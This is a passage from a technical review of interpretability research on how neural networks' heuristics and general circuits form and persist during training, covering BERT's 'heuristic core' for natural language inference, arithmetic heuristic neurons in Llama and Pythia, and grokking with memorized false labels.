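The KL divergence measures how much the subnetwork's predicted probabilities differ from the full model's. The other terms keep t, the fraction of components removed so far, close to a target s, which Bhaskar and colleagues call the sparsity. The search also adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to stop the masks from drifting from the target. At the end, a threshold turns every mask value into 0 or 1.

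The search adds random noise to the mask values, so each seed can produce a different subnetwork. Bhaskar and colleagues ran it with 12 seeds at each of two sparsities. None of these searches removed an MLP layer, so the subnetworks differ only in their attention heads.

At 50% sparsity, all 12 subnetworks scored within 3 percentage points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on Embed-If ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. The best subnetwork scored higher than the full model, which got 33.0% on that subcase, probably because the search had removed some heads that pushed the full model towards "entailment".

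The subnetworks also did well on different subcases. One scored 50.2% on Embed-If but 19.5% on SO-Swap, while another scored 18.0% on Embed-If but 41.4% on SO-Swap. A third did well on Embed-If but not on Embed-Verb. If BERT had learned one procedure for working out sentence structure, pruning should have tended to preserve or damage performance on all the subcases together. The results look more like several additions to the heuristic, each handling particular constructions. On some other HANS subcases, the full model never began to generalize.

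At 70% sparsity, almost every subnetwork scored close to zero on nearly all the misleading subcases but still scored 74 to 76% on MNLI, compared with 83.3% for the full model. A subnetwork can therefore classify most ordinary examples correctly with mostly heuristic behaviour. Between these sparsities, accuracy on HANS fell smoothly. No subnetwork with more than 30% of its components removed generalized as well as the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues found a similar pattern for QQP and PAWS at sparsities of 30% and 60%.

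### Nine shared heads and a growing effective size

Nine attention heads appeared in all 24 MNLI subnetworks, both those that generalized and those that followed the heuristic. If generalization came from competition between separate subnetworks, the two kinds should have had few heads in common. Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core, because the sparsest subnetworks contain them and still fail to generalize.

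If each of the 12 subnetworks at 70% sparsity had kept a random 30% of the heads, all 12 would have shared an average of 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008, heads. Exceeding that number is weak evidence, because the 12 searches pruned the same model for the same objective and should all tend to keep its most useful heads. The subnetworks that partly generalized also kept the heads that survived in the heuristic ones, which is stronger evidence.

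Bhaskar and colleagues also pruned checkpoints from earlier in fine-tuning. The same nine heads appeared in the subnetworks from the checkpoint just before generalization began. To measure effective size at each checkpoint, they pruned the model to sparsities in steps of 5% and took the size of the sparsest subnetwork whose accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the full model's. Effective size stayed roughly flat on MNLI. On HANS, it rose steeply as the model began to generalize, whereas in sparse parity it had fallen.

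Part of this rise follows from how effective size works. Before the model generalizes, it scores near zero on HANS, so any subnetwork that follows the heuristic matches it. Once the model gets many of the misleading pairs right, a matching subnetwork must too. But if a small general subnetwork had taken over and the pruning method had been able to find it, effective size would not have risen like this.

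It is less clear whether the method could have found a general subnetwork, because the search rewards agreement with the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues do not describe a search that used HANS examples to look for one. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) has a more targeted method for a related problem, in which the training data fit both a word-order rule and a rule based on grammatical structure. It uses examples on which the rules disagree to search a single model for two subnetworks, one for each rule.

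Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, show how much this choice can matter. They trained a small transformer from scratch to translate English sentences into Japanese. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects. The out-of-distribution test included sentences like "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", where the phrase describes an indirect object. The full model translated 47.0% of these correctly, while a subnetwork found with the help of out-of-distribution examples scored 91.4% on other sentences of the same kind. On a similar task, turning sentences into logical formulas, the scores were 55.3% and 91.2%.

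A smaller part of the network therefore generalized much better than the whole, the reverse of what Bhaskar and colleagues usually found in BERT. When Kumon and Yanaka erased information about the grammatical relations between words from this subnetwork's activations, it could still translate some of the test sentences. They conclude that even this subnetwork partly relied on a solution that did not use sentence structure, and that the model had learned this solution early in training.

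### Removing the heads from the full model

Four of the nine MNLI heads attend mainly to words that appear in both the premise and the hypothesis. Other heads in the lower layers attend to the previous or next token, and those in the higher layers often attend to the marker separating the two sentences.

A head that matches repeated words could serve both the heuristic and a more general method. The heuristic relies on detecting that "doctor" and "president" appear in both sentences. The general method also has to match the two mentions of "doctor" before it can detect that the doctor advises in one sentence and is advised in the other. The model would therefore plausibly add new heads to existing ones during training instead of learning to match words again.

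Bhaskar and colleagues tested the core by removing its heads from the full fine-tuned model. Three heads stood out: head 5 in layer 2 (L2.H5), head 7 in layer 3 (L3.H7) and head 0 in layer 4 (L4.H0). The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when each head was removed separately and when all three were removed together.

| Test | Intact accuracy | L2.H5 | L3.H7 | L4.H0 | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Additivity gap |
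|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.3% | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.9 | +2.8 |
| SO-Swap | 86.7% | 16.4 | 18.1 | 41.3 | 75.8 | 83.1 | +7.3 |
| Prep | 73.5% | 14.9 | 13.3 | 31.7 | 59.9 | 62.4 | +2.5 |
| Embed-If | 33.0% | 4.5 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 21.1 | 12.9 | −8.2 |
| Embed-Verb | 33.4% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 20.7 | 40.9 | 28.7 | −12.2 |

Removing L4.H0 alone cut SO-Swap accuracy almost in half, while removing a head outside the core lowered it by an average of only 0.5 points. This is good evidence that the model's general behaviour depends on some of the heads in the core. If a separate general circuit had produced the answers for the misleading pairs, removing heads used only by the heuristic should have made little difference or even helped.

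The evidence that the heuristic needs the same heads is weaker. With all three removed, the model still scored 80.4% on MNLI and answered "entailment" on 96.4% of the SO-Swap pairs, as the overlap heuristic predicts. Other heads or the MLP layers may also detect overlap, or the model may lean towards "entailment" for another reason. Only the general behaviour clearly broke, whereas removing the early components should break both if general behaviour is built on heuristics.

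Redundancy may explain this. All the sparse subnetworks keep these heads, perhaps because they have few other ways to detect overlap. The full model has many more heads, so it may not need these ones on ordinary examples. Removing the three heads from a 70% subnetwork, or from the full model at an early checkpoint, would show whether the heuristic depends on them there.

The nine heads also differ in their effects. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on Embed-If by 8.1 points and on Embed-Verb by 5.4. Removing head 11 in layer 8 raised accuracy on all four subcases but lowered it by 2.3 points on MNLI. These two heads fit the name "heuristic core" better than the three in the table, since the model becomes less likely to follow the heuristic without them.

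### Dependence or backup among the three heads

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the drops from removing core heads as superadditive, meaning that the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate ones. They take this as a sign that heads outside the core rely on the core. The drops are superadditive for SO-Swap, where the joint drop is 83.1 points and the separate drops add up to 75.8. For Prep, the joint drop exceeds the sum by only 2.5 points, which could easily be noise with 1,000 pairs per subcase. For Embed-If and Embed-Verb, the joint drop is smaller than the sum.

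The positive gap on SO-Swap suggests that the three heads partly compensate for one another, and the negative gaps suggest that they form a chain. The evidence for a chain is clearest on Embed-If. With L4.H0 removed, accuracy was 21.2%, and removing the other two heads as well lowered it only to 20.1%. Since these two are in earlier layers, they may contribute to Embed-If mainly by supplying information to L4.H0. The negative gap on Embed-Verb is harder to interpret. The separate drops add up to 40.9 points, but accuracy could fall by only 33.4, so the gap could not have been above −7.5.

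The floor and ceiling on accuracy may explain some of the difference between the subcases. All the positive gaps occur on tests where the intact model scored above 70%, and both negative gaps occur where it scored about 33%, so the gaps could differ in sign even if the heads combine in the same way on all four subcases. Measuring the change in the model's logits would help to separate this effect from a difference in how the heads combine.

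Neither sign shows whether heads outside the core depend on it, because the calculation includes only core heads. A better test would remove core heads and later-learned heads separately and then together. If the later heads needed information from the core to work, removing them after the core would do little further damage, and the gap between the two groups would be negative. Researchers could also replace the information that a particular later head receives from L4.H0 without changing what other components receive from L4.H0.

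The evidence for dependence so far is mainly the timing and the single-head drops. The core heads appear in subnetworks before the model generalizes, and the finished model needs some of them to generalize. This could happen because a general method uses the old heads' outputs, or because training changed what the old heads do. Finding the same heads at both checkpoints doesn't show which explanation is right, so one would have to compare what the heads compute at each.

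### Other models and other fine-tuning runs

RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but about ten times as much pretraining text, gave similar results. At 50% sparsity, its 12 subnetworks scored 84.1% to 85.8% on MNLI but 45.6% to 79.8% on Embed-If. They shared 11 heads, which also appeared before generalization, and effective size rose again.

RoBERTa generalized much better than BERT, with 99.4% on SO-Swap and 83.1% on Embed-If, yet it depended less on any one head. Head 11 in layer 6 was the most important for SO-Swap and Prep, and removing it lowered RoBERTa's scores by 9.6 and 19.3 points respectively. RoBERTa may have more backup heads than BERT, or its answers may have wider margins. Bhaskar and colleagues report no joint ablations for this model, so we can't tell which.

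GPT-2 small fits the account less well. Of the misleading subcases where the right answer was "contradiction", its accuracy exceeded 30% only on Embed-If, where it reached 47.4%. Among its subnetworks, sparser ones did better on Embed-If, averaging 33.9% at 60% sparsity and 26.9% at 40%, but worse on pairs where the heuristic was right. Removing some of the 12 shared heads raised accuracy on Embed-If by up to 10.2 points, while removing others lowered it by up to 12.9.

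Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 also learned heuristics for detecting contradictions. If so, a high score on Embed-If does not always indicate generalization, because a crude rule that favours "contradiction" would also raise the score. Accuracy on pairs where the hypothesis does follow can reveal such a rule, and GPT-2's accuracy on some of those pairs fell slightly late in fine-tuning.

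The 12 seeds used with each model also provide limited replication because they vary only the pruning search, not the fine-tuning. The nine-head core therefore comes from one fine-tuned copy of BERT. Among the 100 copies that McCoy and colleagues trained, the best scored 66.2% on SO-Swap, compared with 86.7% for the copy that Bhaskar and colleagues analysed. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT models with ordinary fine-tuning averaged 9.5% on the misleading lexical-overlap pairs, which include SO-Swap and Prep, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points over three seeds. Many copies hardly generalize. The core may be typical of those that do generalize, but one copy is not enough to establish this.

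Both tasks also require a single label for a pair of sentences. That makes it easy to define a heuristic and build tests where it fails, but results on these tasks don't show whether the pattern would appear when a model generates text.

### Heads that may predate fine-tuning

The heuristic core probably comes largely from pretraining. All the QQP subnetworks shared eight heads, and five of these were also in the MNLI core, whereas two random sets would share half a head on average. L4.H0 was the most important head for PAWS as well, and removing it lowered accuracy on the misleading question pairs from 14.8% to 3.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these heads may already have matched repeated words before fine-tuning. They cite Prakash and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models track entities with circuits that exist before fine-tuning.

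*Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (2024) points to the same conclusion. It fine-tunes a pretrained model on a cognitive task and ablates each of its heads. The most important heads had attention patterns that did not look specific to the task, and the same heads in models trained on the task from scratch had not developed those patterns. The paper proposes that the heads formed largely during pretraining, though it does not follow them through that stage.

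If this is right, it would be misleading to say that BERT "first learns" a heuristic core. Fine-tuning may start by connecting existing word-matching heads to the classifier, which produces the overlap heuristic, and later connect them to other heads that take sentence structure into account. The general behaviour would still build on the word-matching heads, but those heads would be general-purpose components that happen to support a heuristic. Pruning BERT before fine-tuning and testing what the nine heads do on ordinary text would help settle this.

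*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) used the pruning method of Bhaskar and colleagues to look for reuse across two stages of training. It trained a transformer on sequences of interleaved brackets, then on natural language, and extracted the half of the attention heads that best preserved performance on brackets. This subnetwork did not match the full network on natural language, so heads outside it were also useful, apparently including those most important for word forms. This result fits the idea that later training adds heads to an earlier structure, but it gives little information about heuristics because bracket sequences follow exact rules.

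### Evidence from larger models

Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more might generalize differently. No published study appears to have repeated their whole experiment, with pruning at successive checkpoints, on a model of that size, though work from 2026 is relevant to parts of it.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) found another shared core of heads in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, this time for contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to favour words that have already appeared in the prompt. In both models, searches on separate subtypes of the task recovered 79 of the 80 heads in the general set. A sum of separate effects explained 52% of the variance for Mistral and 55% for Qwen, and allowing for interactions hardly improved the fit. A large model can therefore share heads across many versions of a task without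 any sign of later heads building on them. But the study covered only finished models, so it could not show whether heads were added during training.

Shared heads may also be too common in larger models to reveal much about a particular task. In one of Li and Subramani's circuit searches, heads and MLPs that appeared in the circuits for all 1,000 of a task's examples made up an average of 38.5% of each circuit. Yet removing a task's own circuit did little more damage than removing another task's. Some heads in BERT's heuristic core may likewise not be specific to one task, especially those that attend to neighbouring tokens or to the separator. One could test this by removing the core and measuring the damage on a task that doesn't involve comparing sentences.

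HANS remains hard for at least one small recent model. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 3 1B by prompting it with examples instead of fine-tuning it. The model scored 52.3%, barely better than always giving the same answer. The paper had identified heads that help models link a displaced phrase to its usual place in a sentence, as with "what" and "read" in "What did the actor read?" Multiplying these heads' activations by 1.5 raised the score to 54.9%, and multiplying them by 0.8 lowered it to 51.6%. These small changes suggest that heads for sentence structure contribute something to this model's performance on HANS, but the experiment did not test whether those heads rely on heads that match words.

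Backup, where other components make up for ablated ones, could also make it harder to compare dependence across model sizes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt, in Llama 3.1 8B and found that other components made up for part of the loss. It also removed half of the eligible heads, including many of the top ten retrieval heads, in models of several sizes, and found that the remaining components repaired less of the damage in larger models. If researchers repeated the BERT experiment at several scales, the drop from removing the core could differ because backup had changed, even if the general behaviour depended on the core to the same extent.

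## Language-model pretraining: heuristics that accumulate without being replaced

Pretraining starts from random weights, so studying it can show where a network's heuristics come from, whereas fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. The best-studied example is arithmetic in general-purpose language models, where Nikankin and colleagues found that narrow rules built up gradually. They did not see these rules replace an earlier mechanism or get replaced by a general circuit.

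### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as one token and therefore has to produce an answer such as "158" in a single step. A few attention heads copy the two operands and the operator to the position of the equals sign. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction or division, while multiplication needs 20. From layer 16 onwards, the MLPs at that position raise the scores of plausible answers. Keeping only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, roughly 1.5%, was enough for the circuit to answer correctly.

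They plotted how strongly these neurons responded to different pairs of operands and identified five types of heuristic.

| Type | What the neuron responds to | A rule that fits 226 − 68 = 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies between two values | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first operand is even |
| Digit pattern | An operand or the result has certain digits in certain places | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
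| Identical operands | The two operands are equal | None |
| Multiple results | The answer is one of two to four particular numbers | None (division only) |

A program then matched neurons to rules. For example, one rule covers subtraction questions with a result between 150 and 180, and about 4,200 questions with operands from 0 to 300 fit it. The program listed the 4,200 questions on which a neuron most promoted the right answer, and assigned the neuron to the rule if at least 60% of them had a result in that range. To measure how much a neuron promoted an answer, the program multiplied the neuron's activation by how strongly its output vector favoured that answer. For rules about a single operand, it used the activation alone, because the neurons that follow these rules often pass information to later layers instead of promoting an answer themselves.

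The program assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule, but the 60% threshold is much harder to reach by chance for some rules than for others. About 9% of subtraction questions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to that range would fall far short of 60%. Half of the questions have an even first operand, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50% on that rule. The program also tried hundreds of rules on each neuron, which gave each one many chances to match a rule by accident. Nobody knows the neurons' true roles, so Nikankin and colleagues set the threshold by estimating by hand how many matches were wrong. For these reasons, their ablations are stronger evidence than the 91% figure.

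### Removing one rule, or all the rules for one question

For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues set the matching neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 questions that fit the rule and 100 that did not. Accuracy on the questions that fit started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. For most rules, accuracy on the other questions fell less.

Accuracy did not fall further partly because the neurons apply their rules imperfectly. A neuron for even first operands might respond to most even numbers but not to 226. The other rules that fit a question also still support the right answer, which may therefore still score highest, but by a smaller margin.

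In a second experiment, Nikankin and colleagues therefore chose neurons for each question from all the rules that fit it. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number from rules that did not fit.

In a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the questions that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons together gave slightly less support to the right answer. The number of rules therefore doesn't explain the model's mistakes, and a model could improve during training by strengthening its existing rules as well as by adding new ones.

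### Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 to step 143,000

Nikankin and colleagues followed the heuristics through training in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model with public checkpoints. They examined it every 10,000 steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint where they found good arithmetic performance, to the end of training at step 143,000.

They took the heuristic neurons of the final model and checked how many already matched the same rules at earlier checkpoints. The proportion rose gradually over training. They then ran each checkpoint's arithmetic circuit twice, once with all of its heuristic neurons and once with only those that were also heuristic neurons in the final model. The shared neurons accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution. The rest came from neurons that later stopped mattering, so training discarded some individual heuristics.

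The last test knocked out neurons on 50 correctly answered questions per operator at each checkpoint. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero throughout the period. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage. If a separate mechanism had been producing the answers at step 23,000, many of them should have stayed correct after the heuristics were removed.

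Nikankin and colleagues conclude from these results that the heuristics emerged steadily and did not replace another mechanism. Their evidence supports this well from step 23,000 onward, but by then Pythia had already trained on about 48 billion tokens (about 2.1 million per step), or 16% of its training data. A table of memorized sums or a cruder set of rules could have formed and disappeared before then. Low accuracy makes earlier checkpoints harder to study, but researchers could still look for a mechanism that produces the few correct answers or consistent mistakes.

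The knockouts also cover only questions that the model answered correctly. For Pythia, this leaves out most of the task.

| Operation | Final accuracy, Pythia-6.9B | Final accuracy, Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 30% | 97% |
| Subtraction | 4% | 96% |
| Multiplication | 27% | 84% |
| Division | 75% | 92% |

Even the division score is less impressive than it looks, because the task ignores remainders. Half of the questions therefore have the answer 0, and a model that always answered 0 would score about 50%. For subtraction, knockouts of the final model were tested only on the 4% of questions it answers correctly. On the other 96%, the same rules may give the right answer too little support, or the model may be doing something else. Llama3-8B shows that models that are good at arithmetic can also use heuristics, but Nikankin and colleagues studied only its final version.

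### Rules chosen by people

The five types of heuristic describe what a neuron responds to, not how the model computes that response. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs information about both operands, and that information could come from a more systematic calculation. In the modular addition network of Nanda and colleagues, individual neurons also follow simple patterns, yet they all belong to one procedure. Removing neurons that promote the right answer would seriously reduce accuracy whether they were separate heuristics or parts of one procedure.

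Some evidence counts against a hidden calculation in the earlier layers. Simple classifiers could not reliably read the answer from Llama3-8B's activations before layer 16, and the three heads that serve all four operations copy information only about the token they attend to. The calculation therefore seems to happen in the later MLPs, but these span 16 layers, which is enough for a procedure with several steps.

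*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a more orderly mechanism in MLPs of this kind. To solve 347 + 231, separate groups of neurons compute 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2, and intervening on one group selectively changes the corresponding digit of the answer. Some neurons that Nikankin and colleagues would classify as digit patterns may belong to these groups. Adding digit by digit is closer to an algorithm than an unordered collection of rules is, but independent groups would still need a way to carry a 1 from one column to the next.

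Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on categories people can recognize. They also warn that models might work differently if they split numbers into single digits.

### The same sums in symbols, words and code

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the heuristics are tied to one way of writing a problem, which would mean the model had to learn a new set for every format. They gave Llama-3-8B and two smaller Llama models arithmetic problems written as equations, word problems and Python code. Performance varied considerably with the format. On multiplication, Llama-3-8B was right 75.4% of the time in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in word problems.

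They ranked the MLP neurons separately for each format and kept those near the top of all three rankings. The overlap was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer, and neurons further down were increasingly specific to one format. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the late-layer MLPs preserved almost all of the model's performance once they took enough neurons from each ranking. Removing the shared neurons quickly reduced performance, while removing equally many random neurons had little effect. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact in every test, so the experiment does not show that the formats share a complete circuit.

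Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right when they were written as code or as a word problem, but wrong when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

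These figures show that the late neurons can produce an answer in either format, but not that the model was close to computing it in the failing format. The copied activations come from a run on the same operands, just before the model answers, so they may already contain the finished answer. The original mistake could have happened earlier, for example when attention heads collected the wrong information about the operands.

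The rules that a shared neuron follows also vary between formats. Naganna and colleagues applied the classification program of Nikankin and colleagues and found that, on average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons had exactly the same set of heuristic types in all three formats. The sets still overlapped considerably, with an average Jaccard index of 0.75 between pairs of formats.

Sharing is much weaker when the numbers are spelled out. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared "44 + 22 =" with "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" and its Spanish and Italian equivalents in 13 models. The median accuracy was 87.4% with numerals, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The average Jaccard index between the top 1% of MLP neurons for numerals and the top 1% for words was 0.145 in English,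 0.078 in Spanish and 0.069 in Italian. An index of 0.145 means that the two sets share about a quarter of their neurons. This is still far above the index of about 0.005 expected for random sets of this size.

Models with more overlap between numerals and English were also more accurate in English (correlation 0.75). The two studies are compatible because Naganna and colleagues selected neurons using only correct answers, while de Varda and colleagues included wrong ones. A model may use similar neurons when it answers correctly in both formats, but often fail to use them in the less familiar one. Both studies examined only finished models, so neither shows whether the shared neurons handled all the formats from the start or came to do so during training.

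### Detecting German before using it

A neuron can respond to something long before the model makes much use of that response. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, observed this in Pythia-70M, where one neuron in layer 3 responds to German text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell German from English using only this neuron's activation. By checkpoint 13 the probe had an F1 score of 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of German text that the probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct.

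They also replaced the neuron's activation with its average on English text and measured the model's loss on German text. The replacement raised the loss by 0.4% at checkpoint 20 and by more than 10% at checkpoint 100. This ablation shows how much the network's predictions depend on the information that the probe found in the network.

Quirke and colleagues traced part of this growing dependence to common German trigrams, which are sequences of three tokens. The model had learned most of the trigrams they studied by about checkpoint 10, but before checkpoint 30 its predictions hardly depended on the German neuron. By the end of training, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. The intact model had improved only slightly on them in the meantime, so a larger increase in loss after ablation need not mean the model has gained an ability.

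The neuron directly raises the scores of common German tokens and also changes what later components compute. To separate these effects, Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron while holding all later components at their normal values, which left only the direct effect. They then kept the neuron's own output but gave the later components the values they had when the neuron was ablated. On the trigrams, most of the damage came through later components. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit because training connected two mechanisms that had already formed separately. They suspect that the connection stops the trigram neurons from responding to text in other languages, but they did not test this.

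Ablation may have had little effect early in training partly because other neurons that distinguish German from English could stand in for the ablated one, but these backups are unlikely to explain the whole delay. At some point in training, 229 neurons could make this distinction with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most of them lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15, yet ablating the main neuron still had little effect at checkpoint 20. Ablating several of these neurons together would have been a better test.

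Quirke and colleagues chose trigrams that depended heavily on the neuron, so these trigrams are not typical of German text. The gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training may also have contributed to the sudden learning around checkpoint 10.

### Changing heads within a stable algorithm

A circuit can also keep working the same way while its components change. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple language tasks. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that retained at least 80% of the model's performance.

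One task was indirect object identification, such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the finished Pythia-160M, the circuit has three stages:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

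One head began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, or around step 14,000, which is well before the earliest checkpoint in the arithmetic study. Late in training, another head stopped identifying the next item in a sequence in a task that involves completing a range of years, just as a head in a later layer became better at it.

To test whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each stage depended on the heads expected to feed into it. For the link from the second stage to the name-mover heads, for example, they ablated the second-stage heads and let the change reach the output only through the name movers. They then divided this effect by the effect of ablating all the heads that could influence the name movers. The resulting percentages were generally above 50% and stayed stable after the circuit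 had formed, even as individual heads gained or lost their roles. For the name-mover and copy-suppression heads together, the percentage exceeded 70%.

The researchers identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint, so they could follow a role from one head to another. But the three stages come from the final model, and the measurements begin only once all the types of head are present, so they provide little evidence about what the model did before then. A score of 50 or 70% also means that other mechanisms could contribute. Tigges and colleagues suggest that backup may keep performance steady when a head drops out, but they did not test this.

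*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) added ablation evidence that different heads matter at different times. Rivière and Trott studied how Pythia models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared the distance between a model's two representations of "lamb" with people's ratings of how closely the meanings were related. In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the word before the noun. Rivière and Trott disrupted these heads' attention by setting the weights that control it to zero or to their values at step 1.

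Disrupting head 1 did more harm early in training, while disrupting head 2 did more harm later, a shift that Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". Disrupting both heads impaired performance more consistently throughout training, and disrupting control heads in the same layer did less harm.

The later head, head 2, was less general than head 1. With "kind of" inserted between the adjective and the noun, head 1 still attended to the adjective, but head 2 mostly attended to the word immediately before the noun. In the original sentences, the adjective always comes immediately before the noun, so head 2's simpler pattern works just as well. A change in which head matters is therefore not necessarily a step from a heuristic towards a general circuit.

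The ablation effect was about 30 times smaller in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-14M, and it disappeared in the layer that matched people's ratings best. Pythia-410M has 384 heads and Pythia-14M has 24, so other heads in the larger model may have compensated. Several of the larger model's heads also still attended to the relevant word when the word's position or part of speech changed, but Rivière and Trott tested ablation only on the original sentences.

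### When one heuristic gives way to another

Heuristics do not accumulate on every task. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil has the larger area. They trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with a small proportion of correctly answered comparisons. When these comparisons made up 0.1% of the data, the models first favoured the country they had seen more often, then the country in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct one.

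The mixture determined which of these stages appeared. The preference for frequent names peaked at about step 200 whatever the proportion of comparisons. With 0.01% comparisons or none, the models never moved beyond the preference for a position. With 1%, they skipped the position preference and went straight to answering correctly. Making all the countries about equally common in the ordinary text greatly weakened the first stage. The stages also appeared in the same order in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, although some models skipped stages on some tasks.

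Chan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict each network's choice from the countries' frequency, position and true size, then measured how much accuracy the predictions lost without each factor. This shows which rule best describes the network's behaviour at a checkpoint. They did not ablate the networks, so it does not show whether the components behind an earlier rule have disappeared. The small models had also seen the test comparisons during training, so they could have answered correctly from memory instead of comparing areas, though a further experiment held out 20% of the pairs.

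The difference from arithmetic may come from how often the heuristics mislead the model. The result of 226 − 68 is between 150 and 180, so a rule that promotes every number in that range promotes the right answer along with some wrong ones. Other rules can narrow the choice, so training puts little pressure on the model to drop this one. A preference for frequent names promotes the wrong answer whenever the larger country is the less familiar one, so training penalizes it. But the preference never disappeared completely. Late in training, the small models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more common name.

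## Heuristics and memories that survive after a general circuit has formed

An early preference can persist, as it did in Chan and colleagues' models, because a general circuit only has to outweigh it on the training data. An older mechanism can remain because the network still relies on it for some training examples, because it never produces a wrong answer in training, or because later components cancel its effect on familiar inputs.

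### Correct sums and false labels in one network

In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) took half of the 9,409 questions in addition modulo 97, replaced the answers to 35% of them with random numbers, and trained a network on the result. The network could learn these roughly 1,650 random answers only by memorizing them, but it needed a general rule to answer unseen questions. Without weight decay, it reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training labels, including the random ones, and also on unseen questions with correct answers.

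The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons. Each neuron added a weight for the first number to a weight for the second, then squared the result. In a general solution, each neuron's weights follow a wave of a single frequency. Squaring the sum of two waves produces their product, which a network needs to add by rotation.

Doshi and colleagues measured how closely a neuron fits this description with the inverse participation ratio (IPR). If ũₖ is the coefficient of frequency k in a set of weights, then

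IPR = Σₖ|ũₖ|⁴ / (Σₖ|ũₖ|²)²

This is the same as taking each coefficient's share of the total squared size, squaring the shares and adding them up. The IPR is 1 if only one coefficient is nonzero, 0.5 if two are equal in size and the rest are zero, and about 0.01 if all 97 are equal in size. A neuron's score is the average IPR of its two sets of incoming weights and its outgoing weights.

The neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time, starting from either end of the ranking.

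| Order of removal | Accuracy on false training labels | Accuracy on true training labels | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR first | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Highest IPR first | Stays high | Falls | Falls |

This is unusually clear evidence that two mechanisms coexist, because each kept working when the other lost neurons. The network apparently memorized mainly the exceptions, since its accuracy on true labels fell without its high-IPR neurons. If it had also memorized the sums it could compute, it should have kept answering them correctly.

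However, these memories remain useful until the end of training, because the general circuit gives answers that don't match the false labels. Doshi and colleagues also pruned the network only after training, so their ablations don't show which group of neurons became important first.

### How weight decay removes the false labels

Memorizing the false labels lowers the training error but uses extra weights, so strong enough weight decay can undo the memorization. The table compares three networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on the same mixture of true and false labels.

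| Weight decay | Accuracy on all training labels | Accuracy on unseen questions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Separate groups with low and high IPR |
| 5 | Between 70% and 90% | Near 100% | More with high IPR |
| 15 | About 65% | Near 100% | Almost all with high IPR |

At a weight decay of 15, the network gave the true answers even to questions with false labels, so it agreed with only the 65% of labels that were correct. At 20, it learned to add and then lost the ability as its weights shrank towards zero. Weight decay alone would remove 5% of every weight per step at a setting of 5 and 15% at a setting of 15. The equivalent figure for Nanda and colleagues' network, which had a tenth of the learning rate, was 0.1%.

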